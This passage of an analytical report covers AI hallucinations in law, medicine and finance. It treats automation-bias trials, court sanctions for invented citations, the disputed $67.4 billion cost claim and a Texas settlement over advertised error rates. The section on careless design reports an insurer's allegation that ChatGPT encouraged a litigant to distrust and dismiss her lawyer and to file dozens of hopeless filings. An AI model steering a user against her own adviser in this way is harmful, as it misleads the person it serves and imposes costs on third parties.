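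*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw the model's general accuracy on tests, and each recommendation came with a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

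Asking different models is a better check than Schwartz's, since they may not make the same mistake as the first. But the researchers planted the errors in the trial, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they are prone to make themselves. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the colours from that of the general accuracy figure.

Doctors may be less deferential at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which a chatbot called PreA helped some specialists. The researchers could do little better than chance at identifying from the doctors' notes which consultations had used it. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence about what doctors do with a wrong recommendation, because the trial did not plant any.

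### Checks left to somebody else

The most common feature of these incidents is that someone left the checking to someone else. Peter LoDuca trusted Schwartz. Michael Cohen assumed his lawyer would look up the citations, and the lawyer thought they came from E. Danya Perry. Nabla relied on clinicians to review its drafts, and the tax companies told customers to confirm the answers.

Each of these people had reason to think that the previous person had checked the output or that the next one would. The last person often had the least information to check it against. A clinician might have only a memory of the visit, and Moffatt would have had to guess which part of the airline's website to believe.

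*Zhang* does not fit the pattern, since Chong Ke apparently had nobody else to rely on. The two patients, who asked a question and acted on the answer themselves, do not fit it either. Their problem was that nobody else was involved until they reached hospital.

### Which lawyers file invented cases

Court records are detailed enough to show what kind of lawyer gets caught. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* draws on 114 American cases from Damien Charlotin's database, with court orders dated from June 2023 to October 2025. In every case, lawyers or their staff submitted filings with errors known or suspected to come from AI.

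Some cases involved more than one firm, so the analysis covers 129 firms and public bodies. Of these, 65 (50%) were lawyers practising alone and 51 (40%) were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, had more than 1,000 lawyers. The false material came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's side in 31%, and the rest did not fit either category. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four cases within 30 days.

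Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the tool. ChatGPT or a product built on it was used in 18 of those, Westlaw's AI tools in six, Anthropic's Claude in five, Microsoft's Copilot in four, and Google's Gemini and the LexisNexis tools in three each. These counts add up to more than 34 because some lawyers had used several tools.

These shares do not show that a lawyer in a small firm is more likely to file an invented case than one in a large firm. To compare the two, we would need to know how many court filings each kind of firm makes and how many of those involve AI, and Pfefferkorn gives neither number. If small firms file most lawsuits, they would dominate the list even with an average error rate. Similarly, ChatGPT may lead simply because more lawyers use it.

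Pfefferkorn's explanation is still plausible. Lawyers in small practices are often short of time and support staff, so a fast drafting tool is attractive and they have fewer colleagues to catch its mistakes. In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, lawyers blamed illness, family emergencies, assistants, IT problems and their own poor judgment. Large firms may generate just as many false citations but remove more of them before filing.

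The same database download contained 160 American cases involving people without a lawyer, more than the sample of lawyers. These people have even less support than the lawyers, and no duty to take courses on the risks.

### Why the sectors look so different

Charlotin's database listed 2,041 court decisions worldwide by 14 September 2026, according to EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*. Some involve alleged but unconfirmed AI use. No comparable list exists for the medical and financial incidents described here, which came to light one at a time through case reports, journalists and a single small-claims decision.

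The number of known cases depends on at least three things:

known cases = number of uses × chance that an error gets past the user × chance that the error becomes public

The share of errors that become public differs greatly between law, medicine and finance, so their numbers of documented incidents can differ even if their tools are equally reliable. Suppose, for illustration, that two professions each use a model a million times, and that one use in a thousand leads to an error that the user misses. Each profession then has 1,000 missed errors. If half of them become public in one profession and one in 500 in the other, the record will contain 500 cases from the first and two from the second.

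In law, opponents check citations and judges publish what they find. Medical notes are private and the audio recordings may no longer exist, so doctors can encounter hallucinations without leaving a public record. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study based on interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, most participants said they had personally encountered hallucinations, including invented references.

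Financial companies can correct errors without making them public. The higher number of documented legal cases is therefore only weak evidence about which sector has the more accurate tools.

### Careless professionals or careless design

One objection is that much of this record documents careless professionals rather than faulty products. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, regardless of who or what drafted it, and can easily look up the cases it cites. If a lawyer filed an unreliable trainee's draft unread, few people would blame the trainee's law school. Pfefferkorn agrees that the lawyer is ultimately responsible.

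Companies influence how much their customers check a model's output. Vendors falsely told lawyers that legal research tools were free, or nearly free, of hallucinations. Pfefferkorn argues that companies' marketing "shouldn't outgun their disclaimers", particularly when they sell to lawyers. People may also not realise that a model wrote what they are reading. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features but only 64% knew it, and warns that users who don't know may treat the output like any traditional source.

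The argument about marketing fits the specialised legal tools better than *Mata*, because nothing suggests that anyone marketed ChatGPT to Schwartz as a legal database.

Experiments give the reply firmer support. In the trial with traffic-light colours, physicians were randomly assigned to see the colours or not, so the two groups should have been about equally careful. The group with the extra cues still reasoned better. The way a product presents its advice can therefore affect how many errors users miss, even when they are equally careful. But not every addition works. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

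None of this excuses a lawyer who never opened the cases, because a poor design and a careless user can both contribute to the same error. It is much harder to blame users who had no professional duty to check. Moffatt was a customer, and the visitors to an eating disorders charity's website had no reason to check its chatbot's answers.

Product Law Perspective's *AI-Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) describes a lawsuit against OpenAI in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman named Dela Torre to distrust her lawyer's advice about a case she had already settled, then helped her produce more than 60 filings. Nippon also alleges that ChatGPT led her to dismiss her lawyer, according to Futurism. Nippon says it spent nearly $300,000 responding. These are one party's claims, and encouraging a hopeless lawsuit is not the same as stating something false. If the claims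 are true, most of the cost fell on an opponent that had never used the chatbot.

### What to compare with human error

People made mistakes in all of this work before language models existed. The Swiss patient's heart specialist, for example, had judged his first symptoms harmless. So a hallucination rate alone cannot show whether a tool makes things worse.

A fair comparison would give people and tools the same task, judge both by the same standard after the usual checking, and weigh how serious each error is. The scribe vendor's figures of 31% for AI notes and 20% for physicians' notes at least came from the same visits. CNET's articles and court filings have no comparable baseline.

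Comparisons between human lawyers and software also depend on which errors are counted. Lawyers misquote cases and misspell their names, but they have little reason to invent a case complete with a docket number. The software will therefore look less bad if the comparison counts every wrong page number instead of only invented cases.

In most of these settings, the tool should be compared with a person working without it. Chanda and colleagues' results allow roughly that comparison. With CORA's help, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so the tool contributed to new errors but there were fewer overall. No group looked at each question twice without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. AI tools also don't always help. *AI Consilium* cites one trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning,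 and another in which it improved their decisions about care but they took longer.

Counting errors also doesn't show how widely they spread. A badly informed adviser misleads their own clients, but a single software upgrade apparently changed what Tessa could say to all its users.

### The $67.4 billion claim

Many business articles claim that hallucinations cost the world $67.4 billion in 2024, but they cite different sources for the figure. FDM Group's *Is your AI lying to you?* (2026) attributes it to unspecified "research". Roche's sponsored post *AI Hallucinations in Banking are a CX Risk* (2026) credits a benchmark report by Glia, which sells AI to banks. Parekh's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* credits the marketing agency Four Dots, and Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* credits the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack.

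Four Dots' *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year* and Spivack's *The Hidden Cost Crisis* (24 May 2025) both take the figure from the website AllAboutAI, which appears to be its origin. *The Hidden Cost Crisis* cites AllAboutAI's 2025 report on hallucinations.

Spivack calls the total "documented losses", but neither he nor Roche explains which losses it covers, who reported them or how anyone separated the cost of hallucinations from that of other software faults. Four Dots gives no method either, and lists the number in a table with only AllAboutAI's name beside it.

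The meaning of the $67.4 billion total depends heavily on how it is defined. Spivack also cites a cost of $14,200 per employee per year for dealing with hallucinations. At that rate, the time of about 4.7 million employees would account for the entire total, even if no false answer harmed anyone. If the total instead means losses like the one Nippon alleges, it would take roughly 225,000 lawsuits of that size to reach it. The known awards and penalties in the incidents above range from 812 Canadian dollars to 10,000 US dollars.

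Several of the companies repeating the claim sell a remedy for hallucinations. Four Dots built a product in which five models check one another, Glia advertises a guarantee against hallucinations, and Spivack's article argues for automated fact-checking. The number could still be correct, but without a published method it is not a usable estimate of harm in 2024.

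## How courts and bar associations responded

American courts could already punish a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case when *Mata v. Avianca* came before Judge Castel in 2023. Judges and professional bodies have since argued about whether AI needs its own rules. They have required certificates, issued written guidance, imposed fines and referred lawyers to regulators. Some states now favour rules requiring whoever files a document to vouch for each authority it cites.

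### Duties that already applied

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in an American federal trial court certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have support. The signer must first make a reasonable inquiry, which for a lawyer includes reading the cases cited. Castel applied the rule in *Mata*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

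The rule also binds people without a lawyer, but a judge can expect less of them because what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances. An opponent who wants sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing. A judge can act sooner by issuing a show-cause order, which requires the signer to explain why they should not be penalized. The penalty may not exceed what is needed to deter the signer and others in the same position from similar conduct.

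Federal appeals courts, which Rule 11 does not govern, can discipline lawyers for unbecoming conduct under their own rules, and they have an "inherent power" to punish abuse of the judicial process. State courts have similar powers. State ethics rules also forbid lawyers from making false statements of law to a court, and disciplinary authorities can suspend those who do, as Colorado's did with Zachariah Crabill.

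### Certificates about AI

On 30 May 2023, about three weeks before the *Mata* sanctions, Texas federal trial judge Brantley Starr ordered every lawyer appearing before him to file a certificate promising either that no generative AI would draft any part of a filing, or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr said he would strike filings from lawyers who did not comply. He reasoned that these programs make things up, may be biased, and are not bound by an oath as lawyers are.

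In late 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar rule of its own, covering both lawyers and self-represented litigants. Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that thirteen judges, professors and practitioners sent comments, and that many considered the rule unnecessary because existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal in June 2024. Its notice, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, reminded lawyers to check their filings and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

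*Mata* is a good argument for certificates. Peter LoDuca signed a brief that Steven Schwartz had researched with ChatGPT, and he did not ask how Schwartz had found the cases. Starr's order would have forced LoDuca either to ask or to certify something he did not know. Unlike a fine, a certificate also comes before the opponent and the judge have wasted their time. For a self-represented litigant, it may be the first warning that chatbots invent cases. Courts can also use disclosure to decide which filings to check closely. According to heise's *AI hallucinations in court*, some American courts have introduced labelling requirements for this purpose.

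One argument against requiring lawyers to certify or disclose AI use is that their signature already vouches for the filing. LoDuca had declared under penalty of perjury that his was true, and it is not obvious that another form would have made him read it. Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI spreads. Heise reports one lawyer's objection that standard law-firm software now includes AI, so nearly every document would need a label. Nor would a certificate about AI address false citations from other sources.

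The objection is strong against broad disclosure, since a judge would learn nothing from a label that appears on every filing. It is weaker against a short warning for people without lawyers, who may never have heard of Rule 11. Comparing error rates in courts with and without certificates would do more to resolve the question than these arguments. Some judges have also used the certificate as a remedy in individual cases. In May 2026, a federal judge in Missouri ordered a self-represented litigant to attach one to every future filing, according to Charlotin's database.

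### Guidance for judges and lawyers

In December 2023, the month a tribunal decided *Harber v HMRC*, the English judiciary issued guidance telling judges that public chatbots do not answer from authoritative legal databases and are a poor way to research anything the user cannot verify. The guidance listed signs that a filing may have come from AI, such as unfamiliar citations and American spelling. If lawyers used AI responsibly, they did not have to disclose it, but a judge could ask them to confirm that they had independently checked the results. Judges could also ask self-represented litigants what checks they had made.

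The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary body whose model ethics rules most states have adopted in some form. Its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on 29 July 2024. The opinion is advisory and applies existing duties to generative AI rather than creating new ones.

The committee advised that competence requires lawyers to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but not expertise. How much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. The duty of candour requires them to review citations before filing and to correct any false statement they have already made to a court. By that standard, Schwartz and LoDuca should have withdrawn the *Mata* citations in March 2023, when Avianca's lawyers first questioned them. The duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set policies on AI and train their staff.

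The committee also gave advice on confidentiality, because some tools learn from what users type and could reveal one client's secrets in an answer to somebody else. It said that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent. If AI drafts a document after 15 minutes of the lawyer's work, the lawyer may bill for those 15 minutes and for the time needed to review the draft, but not for the hours saved. An hourly lawyer is therefore still paid to check the draft, whereas a lawyer on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for checking it and saves time by skipping the review.

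### The English High Court finds guidance insufficient

On 6 June 2025 the High Court decided *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* together. In *Ayinde*, the barrister Sarah Forey had cited five nonexistent cases on behalf of a homeless man who was suing a London council. She denied using AI. The judges, Victoria Sharp and Jeremy Johnson, concluded that she had either deliberately made up the citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

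The second case involved a claim of about £89 million against Qatar National Bank. As in *Cohen*, the lawyer, solicitor Abid Hussain, relied on his client's research without checking it. The client had used AI for the research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

Sharp and Johnson referred both lawyers to their regulators. They held that Forey's conduct met the threshold for contempt of court but did not start proceedings, partly because she was so junior. They also concluded that published guidance had not been enough, and called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

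English courts have continued to receive invented authorities. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. Some of the 25 have little to do with hallucination, such as one in which a police officer had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's statement designed to get the longest possible sentence.

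A senior crown prosecutor also cited an imaginary precedent, according to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The precedent apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". If the report is right, she may not have meant to use a chatbot, and a rule requiring her to disclose AI use might not have made her check the precedent.

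### American appeals courts and their penalties

In September 2025 a California appeals court fined the lawyer Amir Mostafavi $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were invented. He had written drafts himself, asked ChatGPT to improve them, and filed the result without reading it through. According to TrustCitation, the court refused to award his opponents any money, noting that they had not flagged the fabrications.

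That refusal gives opponents a reason to check citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the largest payments result when opponents seek compensation for time spent contesting a filing that cites fake cases. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* recounts that a federal judge in Texas went further in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* and said the court expected all parties to point out such errors. This is a sensible way to catch errors, but it leaves innocent opponents doing work that the filing lawyer should have done.

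In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided on 18 February 2026, the Fifth Circuit had to apply a decision it had made in 2024. The lawyer Heather Hersh had filed a reply brief containing 16 invented quotations and five other serious misrepresentations, although most of the cases she cited were real. She first told the judges that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and did not mention AI. The judges checked the case summaries on the free databases she named and found none of the false quotations. Two of her errors concerned the history of her own case, which summaries of precedents could not have explained. Judge Elrod and two colleagues concluded that AI had drafted most or all of the brief, that Hersh had checked none of it, and that she had not been candid, and they fined her $2,500.

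Her side had nonetheless won the appeal. Six weeks earlier, the Fifth Circuit had cancelled the sanctions at issue, about $33,000 against her firm and another of its lawyers, for reasons unrelated to her quotations. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), Damien Charlotin said that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations "because they were right on the merits".

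In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit dealt with errors from a specialised legal product. Steven Howe represented John Farris, who was appealing against his prison sentence. According to an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges grew suspicious because the file name of Howe's main brief was "CoCounsel Skill Results", after Westlaw's AI tool. They found three faulty citations. One was a quotation attributed to the official commentary on sentencing, and the other two involved real cases that the brief misquoted and misdescribed, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. Howe said he had never used CoCounsel in this way for an appeal brief.

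In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed Howe from the case, denied him payment and referred him to the bar, but left the appeal undecided. This also hurt his client, Farris, who lost his lawyer and had to wait longer for a ruling on his sentence through no fault of his own.

Other judges have been more lenient. Kegler Brown, a law firm, contrasts *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week, *Dec v. Mullin*, and concludes that the courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to enforce it. In a Seventh Circuit bankruptcy dispute, Judge Hamilton found "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and wanted sanctions, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

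In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from November 2026, a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee filed a brief containing quotations that did not exist. When he found out, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that the court did not penalize the firm and made him pay $2,500 himself. The firm had already done much of what managers should do under Opinion 512, including adopting an AI policy and training over 200 of its staff, but these steps did not prevent the errors.

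The table compares five of these penalties. It also includes *LeTennier*, a New York appeal that the New York State Bar Association describes in *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer argued that 90% of his citations were accurate, but he submitted many of the fake ones after learning of the problem.

| Case | What was wrong | Penalty for the false material |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Noland* | 21 invented quotations in the opening brief | $10,000 |
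| *LeTennier* | 23 fake citations | $5,000 |
| *Fletcher* | 16 invented quotations, 5 other misrepresentations | $2,500 |
| *Farris* | 3 faulty citations | Removal from the case, no pay, referral to the bar |
| *Leiske* | False quotations and misdescribed cases, badly corrected | $2,500 |
| Seventh Circuit bankruptcy case | Many erroneous citations | A reminder |

When setting penalties, judges reasonably consider a lawyer's candour and what the lawyer did after learning of the error, not just the number of false citations. But Howe lost his place in the case over three faulty citations, while a lawyer with many more got a reminder, so lawyers could not easily predict from these decisions how a court would penalise the next mistake.

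### Rules about citations instead of AI

Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules in late May 2026. Filings must now include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as UNC Law Library quotes the rule. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to Demir. California's State Bar wants to amend its rule on candour to require lawyers to verify that each authority exists and is accurate.

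The obligations in Florida and Texas, as described, apply to the citation whatever tool produced it, so nobody has to decide whether a search engine's summary or a word processor's suggestion counts as AI. The rules overlap with existing duties but are more specific. It should be easier to show that someone vouched for a nonexistent case than that their inquiry was unreasonable.

The Texas proposal mentions holdings, but under Florida's wording a lawyer could argue that a real case is "accurately cited" even if the brief misdescribes what it decided. Demir reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%) in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support.

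Nebraska's Supreme Court reached a similar position without a new rule. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, it addressed a criminal appeal brief that cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted she had not checked enough but said no generative AI had written that part of the brief. The court did not establish where the cases came from. It removed them and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, because lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a commercial tracker of AI incidents still listed the case as involving generative AI.

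In research published in December 2026, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park measured citation errors in millions of court filings from 2015 to 2025, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). They found that about 6% of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT. They argue that hallucinated citations do not differ in form from human errors, and that courts should not police citations by their origin.

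The Fifth Circuit's 2024 notice about accuracy reminds lawyers of their duties under appellate Rule 6(b)(1)(B). This is apparently an error for Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which *Fletcher* cites for the same purpose.

A reader can usually recover from a mistake like that one because the right rule exists and is easy to find, but no search will find *Varghese*. Sobel and his co-authors account for this difference by asking whether a citation effectively leads to some existing authority, which is a better test than whether a machine wrote it. How the error arose still matters for the penalty, since a typing mistake, an unread draft and a lie to the judge deserve different treatment.

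### Judges' own rulings

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained false material. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a shareholder lawsuit contained invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law on diversity programmes named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, demanded explanations. The judges replied in October that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

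Rule 11 does not cover a judge's own reliance on invented material, because it applies to those who submit documents to the court. The parties have to notice the error and ask for a correction, or appeal. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, decided on 28 May 2026, a California appeals court reversed a judgment and sent the case back. Charlotin lists both a lawyer and the judge as having relied on hallucinated material, including one fabricated case. This kind of failure is more serious than those in the 2023 and 2024 decisions discussed earlier, none of which shows an invented authority getting into a judge's ruling. It could also deprive the winning side of a judgment it deserved, or at least force it to spend time winning again.

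Demir notes that California now requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address hallucinated output. Unlike certificates for lawyers, these policies cover the people who draft rulings.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin records decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations by an opponent, with some exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A case with one false citation counts the same as a case with twenty. Filings that no judge commented on do not appear.

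eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), Bloomberg Government, Vaquill AI (2026) and Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, all give totals from the database. Together with two dated versions of the database itself, they show how it grew:

| Date | Decisions listed |
| --- | --- |
| Early June 2025 | 149 |
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| 25 April 2026 | 1,352 |
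| 30 May 2026 | 1,522 |
| 12 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The total more than tripled in the eleven months after December 2025, but some of the additions were old decisions. Robert's quarterly figures for 2026 are 462, 435, 376 and, so far in the fourth quarter, 117. They sum to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from earlier years. The database listed 712 in late December 2025, so Charlotin has since found about 230 more decisions from 2025 or before, increasing the count for those years by a third.

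He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. US courts publish more decisions than most, which helps explain why they issued 1,492 of the 2,184 decisions listed in October.

People without a lawyer account for about 60% of the American cases, according to UNC Law Library. That is partly because they are so common in court. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that at least one party had no lawyer in 27% of federal civil cases from 2000 to 2019 and in roughly three-quarters of state ones. About 68% of the American cases in the database are federal. At that mix, one would expect around 42% of cases to include a self-represented party:

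0.68 × 27% + 0.32 × 75% ≈ 42%

Self-represented litigants therefore appear more often than would be expected from their numbers alone. The true gap is probably wider, because a case with one self-represented party usually also has a lawyer filing documents for the other side.

### Whether penalties deter

Until the end of 2025, sanctions appeared to be failing as a deterrent, even as fines grew. A judge in April 2025 put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000, and in December a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, according to Bloomberg Government. In March 2026 a federal court in Oregon imposed sanctions totalling more than $100,000 in a single case, heise reports. Yet about 90% of the 712 decisions then on record dated from 2025. Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was "getting worse—not better", and Liu and colleagues concluded that neither sanctions nor newer models had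 stopped the growth.

A rising count does not prove that sanctions fail. If the number of people drafting with AI doubles and the number of cases rises by half, each user is a quarter less likely to end up in the database. Use has certainly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Detection has probably improved too, because judges know what to look for and opponents can be paid for finding errors.

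In 2026, by contrast, the number of decisions fell by 19% between the first quarter and the third, and the daily rate from 1 October to 23 November was about half that of the third quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.1 invented more citations than a 2024 model casts some doubt on this explanation, but they tested no models released after late 2025.

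The fall may also be smaller than it looks, because data for the most recent weeks are always the least complete. If Charlotin later finds 25% more decisions for July to September, the total for those months will reach 470 and exceed the present figure for January to March. His searches have presumably improved since 2025, so the gaps may be smaller now, but it is too early to say that the problem has peaked.

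Sobel and his co-authors found no spike in defective citations through 2025, which is useful evidence about the scale of the problem. If unchecked AI drafts supplied a fifth of all citations, and 6.57% of those were invented (GPT-5.1's rate in the test by Liu and colleagues), they would add about 1.3 percentage points to the usual 6% rate of defective citations. That increase should be detectable in a study of millions of filings. If AI drafts supplied only 1% of citations, they would add less than 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from human mistakes. Invented cases could therefore have multiplied many times over while remaining a small share of all citations. Charlotin told Robert, "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered."

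Deterrence works only if people expect to be caught and punished. The large fines that reach the news are unusual. Of the 50 newest decisions listed on 30 May 2026, all from the previous eleven days, only five carried a monetary penalty, and the largest was $22,749 against a lawyer in an Oklahoma divorce. Another 17 ended in a warning or an admonishment at most, and 11 recorded no sanction. Some cases were still open, with lawyers ordered to explain themselves, so the final penalties will be somewhat heavier. Public embarrassment may hurt lawyers more than the fines do.

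Thirty of those 50 decisions involved people without a lawyer. Deterrence is weakest for them because someone who goes to court once has little reason to keep up with rulings about other people's briefs, and judges are reluctant to impose ruinous penalties. When Oscar Brownfield, who was suing his employer in Oklahoma without a lawyer, cited fictitious cases, the other side asked for $7,000 and the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026).

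Liu and colleagues argue that if courts respond only by raising sanctions, self-represented litigants may stop using AI altogether, because they have no reliable way to check its output. In the United States, commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search, and the federal courts' own system charges by the page. CanLII, a free public database, covers all of Canada's courts, and a Canadian tribunal held that checking a case requires only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge cannot assume that litigants can check a case so easily. Liu and colleagues recommend free access to case law and instructions for litigants on how to verify citations.

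Lawyers have also proposed simpler measures. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes Shay Elbaum's proposal to make anyone citing an unpublished case attach a copy. That would have stopped some invented cases at filing, although a chatbot can produce the copy too, as in *Mata*. Oliver Roberts would have courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a complete count of American sanctions instead of relying on one researcher's searches, but it would still miss false citations that nobody caught. No survey has measured whether lawyers now check their citations more carefully, as the legal writer Bryan Garner points out, and firms have little reason to publicise a change in their habits.

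## How health regulators and medical bodies responded

Few false statements in medical notes become public, so health authorities have had few errors to punish. They have relied on consumer protection law, device law and guidance about who must check AI output. The best-known enforcement action from this period concerned an advertised hallucination rate and involved no injured patient.

### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

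Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records and drafted clinical notes for doctors and nurses. According to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Fighting the Robots*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is also 0.001%.

Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the healthcare AI company Pieces on 18 September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The press release from the Texas Attorney General (2024) states in one sentence that Pieces "made deceptive claims", but in another only that its accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. It does not give the error rate that investigators thought was correct.

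The settlement took the form of an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the state files in court. For five years, Pieces had to:

- explain in its advertising what any accuracy figure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor, as the law firm Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) sets out;
- avoid misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and testing;
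- tell every customer about known or reasonably knowable risks, including injury from inaccurate output, and give them what they need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy", a phrase quoted in Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*;
- answer the attorney general's written questions about compliance within 30 days.

Pieces paid no fine, although Texas's consumer protection law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* notes that a breach of the settlement counts as prima facie evidence of a violation. The state would then have enough evidence to win unless Pieces rebutted it.

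The company denied wrongdoing and maintained that its advertised rate was accurate. It also objected that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products and that nothing showed the public had been at risk (Legal Newsline, *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, 2024). No court ruled on whether the advertised rate was accurate, so the settlement does not prove deception.

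The software stayed on the market after the settlement. Smarter Technologies bought Pieces in 2025 and built a new product on its note-writing technology, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

### What it takes to show one error in 100,000

Very low error rates are hard to demonstrate because a small sample will usually contain no errors even if the true rate is higher than advertised. If 1 in 100,000 summaries contained a severe hallucination, a hospital that checked 100,000 summaries would still have a 37% chance of finding none.

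Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If *p* is the true rate and the checks are independent, the chance of finding no errors in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With *p* at 1 in 100,000, the answer is 299,572 summaries, or about 300,000, without a single severe error. Finding any raises the requirement:

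| Severe errors found | Summaries needed to show a rate below 1 per 100,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |

Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough to check 300,000 of them. Finding the physician time is harder. If checking one summary against the patient's record takes five minutes, checking 300,000 would take 25,000 hours, more than twelve years of full-time work for one physician.

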